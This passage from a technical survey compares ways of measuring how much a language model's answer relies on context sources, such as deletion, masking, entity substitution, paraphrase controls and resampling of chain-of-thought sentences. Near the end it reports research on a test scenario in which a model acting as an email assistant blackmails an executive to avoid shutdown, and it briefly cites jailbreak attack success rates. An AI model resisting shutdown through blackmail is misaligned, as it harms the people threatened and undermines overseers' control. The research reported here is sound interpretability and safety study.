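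Tang and colleagues deal with this by scoring repeatedly. They find the messages that a claim depends on, then the earlier messages that those depend on, and so on. On one set of conversations, a single round of ContextCite with Qwen2.5-7B found about 41% of the original sources, while repeated scoring found about 85%. Repeated content is probably not the only reason the single round found just 41%. The conversations had a median of 77 sentences, but ContextCite used only 64 altered contexts, and Tang and colleagues suggest that its sparse fit missed some sources as a result. Also, language models produced most of the reference answers, and humans reviewed a sample.

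Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, use attention blocking only to test their method, MACS, which ranks context tokens by how consistently they receive strong attention across the model's layers. To check the ranking, they block up to 20% of the context's tokens, starting with the highest-ranked in one test and the lowest-ranked in another. If the ranking is good, blocking the highest-ranked tokens should change the answer more. They avoid deletion because it would shift the other tokens' positions and require tokenizing the text again.

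It's unclear which kind of block Lan and colleagues used. They write that no position can read a blocked token, which suggests a full block. But they also describe changing the mask during generation and making the token invisible to later generation steps, which would fit a late block. On 350 questions with Llama 3.1-8B, the difference between the two orders was 0.315 on a measure of overlap with the original answer, compared with about zero for a random ranking. MACS therefore found tokens that mattered, whichever block they used. If the block began late, though, the difference probably understates how much those tokens mattered.

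### Overwriting the embeddings

Overwriting a source's embeddings with zeros differs from blocking attention to it because the source's tokens still take part in the computation. In many models, a zero embedding produces a zero key in the first layer, so $a_{tj} = 0$. Since $e^0 = 1$, the token still adds 1 to the denominator of the attention formula, whereas a blocked token adds 0. A hundred such tokens can take a large share of the attention while contributing no information. Their positions also attend to earlier text, so they pick up information in later layers.

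*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a measurement for average embeddings. The paper studies models that accept text, images, audio and video. It masks sources because deleting a second of audio would shift everything after it. The standard mask is a placeholder of the same length: blank tokens for text, a black image for a picture, silence for audio and black frames for video. The paper uses fixed-answer scoring and reports the drop in average log-probability per token.

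As a check, the researchers also replaced a source's embeddings with their mean. The document questions each came with 15 quotes, about ten text passages and five images. The table gives the drops for these questions, and its last column converts each drop into the average factor by which the answer's tokens became less probable. The blank-mask figures are for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

| Hidden source and mask | Drop (nats per token) | Factor |
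|---|---|---|
| Random text passage, mean embeddings | 1.70 | 5.5 |
| Random quote, blank placeholder | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| Highest-ranked quote, blank placeholder | 0.31 | 1.37 |

With mean embeddings, hiding a random passage cost more than five times as much as hiding the most important quote behind a blank placeholder. The cost was 1.70 nats whichever passage they hid, so it can't have come from what the passages said. The score can be thought of as a sum,

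$$R_i = D + I_i,$$

where $D$ is the damage from the mask itself and $I_i$ is the effect of losing the information in source $i$. Passages differ in how much they help with a question, so $I_i$ should vary. A score that stays the same must consist almost entirely of $D$. An auditor who saw only the 1.70 for one passage would conclude that the answer relied on it heavily, but an irrelevant passage would have scored the same. Yan and colleagues explain that a passage whose tokens all have the same mean embedding is unlike anything the model has seen.

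Subtracting the drop in log-probability from hiding random sources largely solves the problem for audio and video. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, hiding the highest-ranked fifth of an audio clip lowered the log-probability by 0.069 nats per token more than hiding a random fifth when the mask was silence, and by 0.078 more when it was mean embeddings. The corresponding figures for video were 0.016 and 0.014. An average of similar sounds or frames may still resemble a real input, but an average of many different words doesn't correspond to any word.

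Subtraction is much riskier for text because it assumes that $D$ and $I_i$ are additive. Once the mask has made the answer's tokens more than five times less probable, the model may no longer be using the remaining passages normally, so losing a useful passage could have a larger or smaller effect than it would in an intact prompt. Yan and colleagues don't use mean embeddings for documents.

Blank placeholders did far less damage, but the result doesn't prove that they are harmless. About 19% of the quotes contained relevant evidence, so some of the 0.03 probably reflects lost information. Hiding a distracting quote can also raise the answer's probability and offset some of the damage elsewhere. The choice of replacement has been known to matter since at least a 2021 comparison by Hase and colleagues, and the size of the drop also varies by model. In the same test, it was 0.04 nats per token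 with Qwen3-Omni-30B and 0.08 with MiniCPM-o 4.5, so an auditor should measure it on the model under audit.

### Can the model detect that something is missing?

A placeholder can also add information. "[REDACTED]" indicates that someone removed text from the prompt, while deletion leaves no such sign. The model may then refuse to answer or guess what the missing text said, and either could lower the probability of the original answer.

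*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify missing text. The researchers gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini-2.5-flash, averaged 71.2% on F1, which accounts for both missed lines and lines wrongly reported as missing. When the researchers instead inserted lines into poems, the three models tested on this task identified the insertions almost perfectly.

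Marking each gap with a placeholder such as "<missing line>" raised the scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because attention matches queries to keys, and a placeholder gives the model a key to attend to where a gap has none. If they are right, a deleted source and a fully blocked one should be about equally hard to detect, apart from the gap in positions that a block leaves. Blank tokens do have keys, but they don't indicate that anything is missing.

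These results apply only partly to reliance scores. The models in AbsenceBench saw both versions of the document and were told to look for differences. A model under audit sees only the altered prompt and answers a different question. AbsenceBench therefore shows that a placeholder makes missing text easier to find, but not that the placeholder will make a model change its answer. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding unmarked gaps.

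An auditor can test whether a model is reacting to the "[REDACTED]" marker itself by masking an irrelevant passage twice, once with the marker repeated to the passage's length and once with the same number of blank tokens. If only the "[REDACTED]" version lowers the answer's probability, the model is probably reacting to the marker, and the scores of relevant passages masked with it are likely too high as well.

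## What changes when a source is replaced with different text?

Replacement puts readable text in the source's place, so the prompt has no gap or marker. If the new text is about as long as the old, later passages keep nearly the same positions. But the new text also affects the model's output. A replacement score measures how much more the old text favoured the answer than the new text does, so it can be high because the new text makes another answer more likely, even if the old text contributed little.

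### The old text's effect and the new text's effect

Write $C_i^{\text{del}}$ for the context with source $i$ deleted and $C_i^{s'}$ for the context with the text $s'$ in its place. The replacement score then splits into two parts:

$$T(C) - T(C_i^{s'}) = \bigl[T(C) - T(C_i^{\text{del}})\bigr] + \bigl[T(C_i^{\text{del}}) - T(C_i^{s'})\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the deletion score, and the second is the effect of the new text. In the invented Paris example, replacing the passage with one that names Lyon gave a score of 2.89 nats, of which 0.69 comes from losing the old passage and 2.20 from adding the new one. If the model could answer equally well without the old passage, deleting it would leave the answer's probability at 0.90. But if the Lyon passage still lowered that probability to 0.30, the old passage would score 1.10 nats despite having made no difference. The split is only as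 reliable as the deletion score, and deletion has side effects too.

Analysts use three kinds of replacement, which differ mainly in how large they make the second bracket:

- Neutral filler has no bearing on the question and should ideally make the second bracket zero.
- Text from other examples is a real passage or value that belongs to another question or document. It reads naturally but may suggest a rival answer.
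- A false variant keeps the source and changes one fact in it, so the new text directly supports a different answer.

### Is filler neutral?

Unrelated text can stop a model from giving an answer it has learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* and is then asked for the name after a passage about medieval poetry. It cites 2024 work by Cheng and colleagues in which six models did not give the answer they had learned in over 60% of such cases.

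The prompt's instructions can make the effect much stronger. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions about well-known facts. The model had instructions to answer only from the passages, and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". With the retrieved passages, 77.6% of its answers were correct. With three true but unrelated passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it was correct 83.7% of the time.

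As with deletion under such an instruction, a high score here may mean only that the model refused to answer, since it could produce most of the answers from memory. The run without passages used a different instruction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the filler from that of the instruction. To compare filler with deletion, an auditor should use the same instruction for both.

Filler on the right subject has a different problem, because it can mislead the model. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) compared deleting one of five retrieved passages with replacing it with a related passage that didn't support the answer. They describe deletion as a test of necessity, and replacement as a test of whether the model withstands misleading text. Both edits substantially reduced the number of correct answers. On HotpotQA with Qwen-3 8B, both also changed the model's recorded behaviour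 by about the same amount, 0.61 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, half of that measure depends on which passages the model reports using, and this list has to change if the edit removes a passage that was on it. The similar values therefore don't show that the two edits had the same effect on the answers.

Averaging the results from several unrelated replacement passages reduces the influence of any rival answer that one of them suggests. It doesn't remove an effect they all share, such as the refusals in Fasolino's test.

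### Omitted words and neutral words in ConceptX

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) directly compares omission with replacement, using single words in short prompts as the sources. Its subset method, ConceptX, alters many combinations of content words and has the model answer each altered prompt. It then scores each new answer's semantic similarity to the original. A word's reliance score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it is absent.

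The variants of ConceptX differ in how they remove a word. One omits it, another replaces it with a neutral word chosen by GPT-4o mini, and a third replaces it with an antonym from a lexical database, or a random word if the database has none. In the prompt "Describe the ideal qualities of a leader in a team", ConceptX scores four content words. Omitting them leaves "the ideal of a in a", while neutral replacement gives a complete sentence, "Mention the ideal aspects of an individual in a group".

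Amara and colleagues tested the scores on phrases from film reviews. They removed the word each variant ranked highest and measured how much a separate classifier's sentiment estimate changed. A larger change means the variant's top-ranked word was more important. Removing a random word changed the estimate by about 0.13 for every model.

| Model | Omission | Neutral word | Antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
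| Gemma-3-4B | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.297 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.232 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.291 | 0.259 | 0.246 |

Omission did better than neutral replacement on three of the four models. On the fourth, Mistral-7B, neutral replacement led by 0.006, less than the typical variation between random samples of reviews. Amara and colleagues also tested prompts designed to make Mistral-7B give harmful answers. Removing the word that the omission variant ranked highest reduced the attack success rate from 46.3% to 24.2%, while removing the neutral variant's top-ranked word reduced it to 28.1%.

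A test that removes words may favour scores computed by removing words. When Amara and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked word with an antonym instead of removing it, the attack rates were almost equal, at 30.8% and 30.9%. But omission still did better in the sentiment test on the same three models, so the choice of test doesn't explain the whole difference.

Another likely reason is that the replacement words often weren't neutral. The instructions to GPT-4o mini ruled out synonyms, but it still replaced "happening" with "occurring" and "story" with "narrative". Replacements like these hardly change the prompt, so the original word gets a low score however much it mattered. It also replaced "hide" with "display", nearly an antonym, which could itself change the answer. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that semantic neutrality is hard to define. Their results don't support the assumption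 that a grammatical replacement gives better scores than a broken sentence.

### Entity substitution

The false variant comes from entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* to study conflicts between a passage and a model's memory. They took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, date or number, and asked again. In one example, the edited passage says that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers "Germany" when asked whom the country fought in the First World War.

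In the main experiment, the replacement was the answer to another question in the same dataset and had the same type as the original, such as a person for a person. Other tests used replacements of a different type, such as the United Nations for Saint Peter in a passage about who guards the gates of heaven. When the original answer was a date or number and the replacement was a name, the model returned the original at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. On such questions, it also answered with the replacement name more often when the person was famous than when they were obscure. The passage lost the same fact whichever name replaced it, so these differences must come from the new text.

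Longpre and colleagues summarise the outcomes with the memorisation ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of new answers that give the original value and $p_s$ is the share that give the substitute. The ratio ignores all other answers. Suppose 20% of the answers repeat the original, 50% give the substitute and 30% give something else. Then $M_R$ is about 0.29, which suggests that memory won in 29% of cases, although only 20% of the answers stayed the same. A reliance score based on agreement with the original answer would count the other 80% as changed.

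Those other answers were common in the experiments, making up at least 15% of all answers even when the replacement was another name for the same person or place, though some of these were different wordings of the original answer. The models were versions of T5, which is much older and smaller than today's models, so the exact rates matter less than how they varied with the replacement.

A low memorisation ratio is also ambiguous. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a model's ratio for a question may be near zero because the model never learned the original answer. In that case, its agreement with the edited passage doesn't show that it would follow the passage over an answer it had learned.

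### The substitution protocol in *Cited but Unused*

The test that Abbas and colleagues use to label claims as contextual or parametric is an adaptation of entity substitution. In full, it has five steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and adds citations.
2. A program looks for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It discards the case if the question also contains the number, since the model could copy it from there.
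3. The program chooses a false value. By default, it moves a year by 18 to 40 years.
4. It replaces the number everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
5. The model answers the same question again, and the program checks which value the new answer contains.

When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B gave 1967 as the release date, so the claim counted as contextual. The model still wrote 1977 for the film *Smokey and the Bandit* when the edited passages dated it to 1952, so that claim counted as parametric.

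Abbas and colleagues ran the protocol on 800 questions for each model. The rate in the table is the number of parametric claims divided by the number of labelled claims, so it is a memorisation ratio for numbers. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model gave both values and objected to the source.

| Model | Parametric claims | Rate | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0% |
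| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 0.9% |

The rate generally rises with size among the Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B has the highest rate although it is smaller than Qwen2.5-14B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four, while changing the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

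These labels are only indirect evidence of how the model produced its first answer. The edit creates a conflict between the passage and the model's parametric knowledge that usually didn't exist when the model wrote that answer, and the test shows only which of the two the model follows when they conflict. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have used a passage for its first answer and still not follow the edited version, in which case the label "parametric" would be wrong.

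To score each passage separately, an auditor could edit one at a time. But any other passage with the same fact would then contradict the edited one, and the score would partly measure how the model handles conflicting passages. In principle, the auditor could put a different false year in each passage and check which year the model repeats. That would identify the passage the model uses when passages conflict, which isn't necessarily the one it used originally.

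The protocol works only on answers that contain a suitable number to edit. About 70% of the answers in the main dataset did, but only 16.5% of those in a set of longer explanations. A false variant may also be no better than deletion as a baseline. Abbas and colleagues found that edits favouring a competing value did not distinguish contextual from parametric claims better than deletion did, contrary to their expectation.

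### How false should the replacement be?

Abbas and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller and larger changes to the year. The table shows the share of labelled claims that kept the original value.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Every row uses the same model, questions and original passages, so the differences in each column come from the false values. If a claim scores 1 when the original value disappears and 0 when it returns, the average score for Qwen2.5-7B falls from 0.95 to 0.84 as the false year moves further from the truth. The passages would look less influential only because the edited versions were less believable. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the rate as a measure of resistance to contradicting evidence, and consider the smallest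 change the closest to a test of origin. The model is less likely to reject a plausible false year for conflicting with common sense.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, found the same pattern with more gradual changes. Across 1,294 questions, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and altered names by degrees, from "Bob Green" to "Rob Greene" and then "Blob Lawnface". The models they analysed adopted the document's value less often the further it was from the model's own answer.

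One of their examples also shows a weakness in labels that compare the answer with only two values. A document gives 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and 30 mg with it, so the 30 must have come from the document. When the dose in the document was changed to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45, but when it was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20. Abbas and colleagues' rule would label the claim contextual after the 45 mg edit and give it no label after the other three, because 20 is neither the original value nor the false one. A score that only checks whether the answer changes from 30 would be 1 in all four cases.

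Changing one value can leave the rest of a passage inconsistent with it, as when a passage dates the iPhone to 1967 but describes modern phones. An analyst could instead write a completely new false passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* contrasts such implausible edits with fluent false passages, which models followed 96% of the time in 2024 work by Xie and colleagues. But *MemoReason* (2026) notes that rewriting a passage can alter its sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the reasoning the question requires, and avoids this by filling the same templates with true and fictitious details. For a reliance score, a small, plausible edit is usually safer because it changes fewer things at once.

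### Edits that miss the original value

An edit that misses a copy of the original value makes the answer look less dependent on the context than it was. The first version of Abbas and colleagues' protocol edited the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage could have 2029 in its text and still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics". If the model answered 2016, the protocol counted the claim as parametric, although the model could have read the year in the title.

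They noticed this when people checked 97 labels and disagreed with 18, 15 of them for this reason. After they edited the titles too and discarded cases with the value in the question, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a dataset of questions whose answers are lists, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. Section headings, tables, image captions and file names could cause the same problem in an audit.

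An automatic edit sometimes leaves the source unchanged. Fasolino used rules to swap names, change numbers or insert a negation, and logged which passages each rule altered. In runs meant to change the numbers in all three passages, the rule altered all three only 6% of the time, because most passages had no suitable number. The rates for names and negations were 29% and 37%. In 418 of 1,323 runs, no passage changed. Without the log, an analyst would read an unchanged answer in these runs as evidence that the model hadn't relied on the passages, although it had received the original passages.

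### Answers that contain both values

A model can also detect the replacement. In 140 cases, or 25.7% of its records, Qwen2.5-14B's answers gave both values and disputed the source. When asked what year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year 2029 with citations, then added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be a mistake. The smaller Qwen models produced one answer of this kind in total.

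The score for such an answer depends on the matching rule. A program that searches for the false value records reliance on the passages, while one that searches for the original value may find that too and record none. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual because they assert the passages' value. Excluding them would raise the model's parametric rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Human annotators often disagree with this classification. In a check of 120 of the model's answers, the majority of annotators disagreed with the automatic label on 20, and 15 of those followed the passage while objecting to it.

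More plausible replacement values reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Qwen2.5-14B produced objections in 43 cases when the false year was two to five years off, compared with 193 at the largest distance. Fasolino found a similar mixture in a different model, where 57.6% of the responses that repeated a false value also didn't commit to an answer. An auditor should therefore count answers that simply adopt the new text separately from those that give both values or repeat a value without endorsing it.

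A model may interpret the replacement text in an unintended way without objecting to it. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) put implausible interventions into medical questions and examined the models' written reasoning. Once the context contained evidence, the models mostly showed no sign of noticing anything wrong. In other cases they treated the intervention as plausible but reinterpreted it to fit what they already knew. A model that does this may keep its original answer because it has read the false text as a version of the true one. The source would then get a low score even if the model had relied on it.

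## What does paraphrasing a source show that removing it does not?

Deleting, masking or replacing a source removes its information, while paraphrasing keeps the information and changes the wording. Using a paraphrase as the ablation baseline therefore measures how much the answer depended on the source's wording. A paraphrase can also serve as a control, because it shows how much the answer changes when the text is edited in a way that shouldn't matter. A deletion score no larger than that change is weak evidence that the answer relied on the source's information.

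### Wording or general sensitivity?

Write $C_i^{\text{par}}$ for the context with source $i$ paraphrased. The deletion score then splits into two parts:

$$T(C) - T(C_i^{\text{del}}) = \bigl[T(C) - T(C_i^{\text{par}})\bigr] + \bigl[T(C_i^{\text{par}}) - T(C_i^{\text{del}})\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the paraphrase score. The second is the deletion score the passage would have had if it had been written in the paraphrased wording. In the invented Paris example, the deletion score is 0.69 nats and the paraphrase score is 0.02, so the second bracket is 0.67 nats. The model therefore relied on the passage's content and hardly at all on its exact wording.

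Suppose instead that the paraphrase lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.50, for a score of 0.59. The answer may have depended on the passage's particular words, or it may be so unstable that almost any edit to the prompt would lower its probability. To find out which, an analyst can paraphrase an unrelated passage of similar length. If the probability falls about as far, the original drop is weak evidence that the answer depended on the first passage's wording.

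The target quantity also affects the paraphrase score. If a passage says "physician" and the answer copies the word, changing the passage to "doctor" may make the original answer much less probable. Fixed-answer scoring would then show a drop, but a semantic score would show almost none because the regenerated answer means the same thing.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) paraphrases test queries to check whether fine-tuned models misbehave because those queries share words with the training queries. This tests reliance on wording in training data rather than in a context. On gender equality, rewording substantially reduced the Qwen models' misbehaviour, but it stayed well above the level before fine-tuning. On physical safety, rewording had little consistent effect. Shared wording therefore partly explains the misbehaviour on gender equality, but it is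 not the main explanation in either case.

### Why every edit needs a comparison

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for paraphrase as a control edit. It covers attributes of people described in prompts, such as a patient's gender, rather than retrieved passages. Researchers often change one such attribute, run the model again and conclude that the attribute caused any change in the output.

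Yang and colleagues argue that this doesn't follow, because every edit is a compound treatment. Changing "male" to "female" also changes the vocabulary and token statistics of the prompt, and there are many ways to write that a patient is female. The effect of gender has a definite size only if all those wordings lead to the same result. This condition, known in causal inference as treatment variation irrelevance, often fails for language models.

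One remedy is to vary the wording and check whether the effect stays the same. *RAG-Stress* (2026) compares strict and soft instructions about following the supplied documents, then repeats the comparison with two rewordings of each. The difference between strict and soft was clear in all six comparisons, and rewording had no detectable effect on it.

Yang and colleagues take another route. They measure how much a harmless rewording changes the output and test whether the targeted edit changes it more. Their procedure for each prompt has three steps:

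1. Count the token edits that the targeted change requires, as a share of the prompt's tokens.
2. Have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original prompt while changing about the same share, within half a percentage point. It gets up to 50 attempts, and if none fits, they take the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.
3. Run the model on all three prompts and compare the two changes in its output.

In one 58-token vignette, the gender swap changes a single token, so the paraphrase also changes one, turning "somewhat" intense ache into "fairly" intense ache.

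The second step matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. As the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of flipped answers rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. An edit's effect would therefore look small next to that of a much larger paraphrase and large next to that of a much smaller one.

For the comparison, let $d$ be a measure of how far apart two outputs are, $p_j$ the original prompt, $p_j'$ the targeted edit and $p_j''$ the paraphrase. For each prompt,

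$$\Delta_j = d(p_j, p_j') - d(p_j, p_j'').$$

They then use a one-sided paired $t$-test to check whether the average $\Delta_j$ is greater than zero. Pairing compares each prompt with itself, which helps because some prompts are much more sensitive than others. For measures that give one number for the whole dataset, such as the flip rate, they resample the prompts with replacement at least 1,000 times and count how often the difference disappears.

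### What survived the comparison

The first test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after filtering out cases where gender matters clinically. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, and chance could easily explain the difference ($p = 0.27$). Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers overall, but it changed more after gender swaps than after paraphrases (7.4% against 6.0%, $p = 0.038$).

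Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. It has 100 clinical vignettes, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two Llama 3.1 models gave 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect.

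Despite these null results, gender may have had a small effect that 100 vignettes are too few to detect. But the method can detect a large one. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrases did.

A small effect also remained in a larger dataset, Bias-in-Bios, where two Qwen3 models decided whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5. The log-odds varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. The share of answers that changed was less than one percentage point higher with the gender swap than with the paraphrase.

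Running the unchanged prompt several times is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. On MedPerturb, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them more than a paraphrase did. The two tests use different statistics, so Yang and colleagues don't claim that the choice of control explains the whole difference between these results.

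### Which measure detects the difference?

Yang and colleagues compare three groups of measures. The flip rate, mutual information and the phi coefficient use only the final answers, and the last two measure how closely the answers to the original and edited prompts agree. The second group uses the model's probabilities. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of the answer options before and after an edit, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

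$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k) \ln \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of $P$ and $Q$ from their midpoint, which makes it symmetric and bounded. The third approach, regression, estimates the direction of the shift as well as its size.

The probability measures were much more sensitive than those based on final answers, because probabilities can shift without changing the answer. In simulations based on a question to which the model nearly always answered yes, mutual information and phi did not detect the simulated effect at any size. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller Qwen model's gender effect was no longer significant when measured by flip rate ($p = 0.093$), but it was still significant when measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence ($p \approx 0.00002$).

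Both divergences ignore direction, though, so they can miss a systematic effect. Suppose one edit raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1 in every prompt, while the paraphrases raise them by 1 in half the prompts and lower them by 1 in the rest. The changes are about equally large, so a test that compares only their size may find no difference, even though only the first edit consistently shifts the model toward "yes".

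A directional test might have given a different result on DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios with stated demographics. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average over 70 scenarios. Yet Yang and colleagues used only non-directional tests, and none of the 14 demographic changes they tested exceeded the effect of paraphrasing. Reliance scores already have a sign, so an auditor should keep it when comparing them with a control.

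### From patient attributes to passages

The paired test carries over directly when an auditor has many questions. For question $j$, the auditor deletes one passage, separately paraphrases the same passage, and computes

$$\Delta_j = R_j^{\text{del}} - R_j^{\text{par}}.$$

If the average over questions is clearly above zero, the passages supplied something that changing the text alone doesn't disturb. The average doesn't show whether any particular answer relied on its passage.

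For a single answer, the auditor can write $m$ paraphrases of the passage and see where the deletion score falls among theirs:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : R_i^{\text{par},k} \ge R_i^{\text{del}}\}}{m + 1}.$$

Suppose 19 paraphrases of a passage score between −0.10 and 0.15 nats. A deletion score of 0.69 exceeds all of them, so $p = 0.05$, the lowest value possible with 19 paraphrases. A deletion score of 0.12 lies within the range and could come from ordinary sensitivity to wording. Testing ten passages with a corrected threshold of 0.005 would require at least 199 paraphrases per passage, so many auditors will have to report the range without a significance test.

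Matching the number of changed tokens is harder for passages, because deletion changes every token while a faithful paraphrase has to keep names, numbers and many common words. Yang and colleagues' paraphrases came within half a point of the target in 97.5% of cases when the targeted edit changed at most 5% of the tokens, but in only 22% when it changed more than 20%. The test therefore suits a false variant better than a deletion. Changing one year alters only a few tokens, and a paraphrase can easily change as many elsewhere in the passage.

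Paraphrasing a source leaves the prompt complete and readable, so it can't measure how much of a deletion score comes from the gap or the shorter context. Removing random text is a better control for those effects.

The ranking of the sources may depend on wording. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) scores parts of a prompt before and after paraphrasing it. With the paper's own method, the overlap between the top-ranked parts was 0.86 on average, and the stability of the scores was 0.69. An auditor can test for this dependence by repeating the deletions on a paraphrased context, as in the second bracket of the equation at the start of this section.

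### Redrawing a sentence

An analyst can also vary a piece of text by having the model write it again. This is possible with reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. Each sentence in the chain becomes context for later sentences, so the analyst can score it as a source.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 chains of thought by a 14-billion-parameter model, on ten difficult mathematics problems. To score sentence $S_i$, they proceed as follows:

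1. Keep everything before $S_i$ and have the model continue 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence $T_i$ and ends with an answer.
2. Keep $S_i$ as well and again have the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations in which $T_i$ differs in meaning from $S_i$. A separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their lists is below 0.8, the median in the dataset.
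4. Compare the answers in the two sets.

Their score, counterfactual importance, is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A)\,\bigr],$$

where $A'$ is the answer after a redrawn sentence, $A$ is the answer after the original, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". Without the third step, the score is called resampling importance.

An invented example shows why the third step matters. With the original sentence, the model answers correctly 90% of the time. Of 100 redraws, 80 repeat the same idea, and the model's accuracy with them is also 90%. The other 20 say something different, and accuracy with them is 40%. Average accuracy over all 100 redraws is 80%, so the original sentence seems to raise accuracy by 10 points. Compared with only the 20 redraws that differ in meaning, it raises accuracy by 50 points.

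The filter thus removes the paraphrases, which a control edit would keep. An analyst could estimate the effect of wording by comparing the original sentence with the discarded redraws, and the effect of meaning by comparing it with the redraws the filter keeps.

Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences expressing a plan or doubt had more influence than those carrying out calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. That sentence sharply raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, didn't detect this effect because the model hadn't done the calculation yet.

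The filter leaves an unreliable estimate if fewer than about ten redraws differ in meaning, which is most likely for sentences that the preceding text almost fully determines. Cosine similarity is also a rough test of meaning. It would probably count "The answer is 19 bits" and "The answer is 20 bits" as the same sentence, although the difference determines whether the answer is correct.

### When the idea comes back

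A model can also drop an idea in one sentence and state it again three sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample repeatedly until the idea no longer reappears, and they call the number of rounds this takes the sentence's resilience. They then compute a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, using only continuations in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears later.

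They applied it to a test scenario in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive will shut it down and that he is having an affair. In the chains of thought that led to blackmail, statements about the model's survival disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them completely hardly changed the outcome. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. Under the simpler score, all types of sentence had appeared about equally important.

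However, the stricter score selects continuations by what the model wrote later. A continuation that never again mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever effect the original sentence had. Some of the importance of planning sentences may come from this selection.

Macar and colleagues also compared redrawn sentences with sentences from elsewhere by inserting expressions of doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the chains of thought. Some were handwritten, some came from other models or other runs, and some were the model's own redraws at that point, filtered for the intended meaning. The handwritten sentences and those from other models or runs changed the blackmail rate little on average, while redraws sometimes eliminated blackmail. The model carried on as if nothing had been inserted after 11% of the redraws, compared with 25% to 28% of the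 other sentences.

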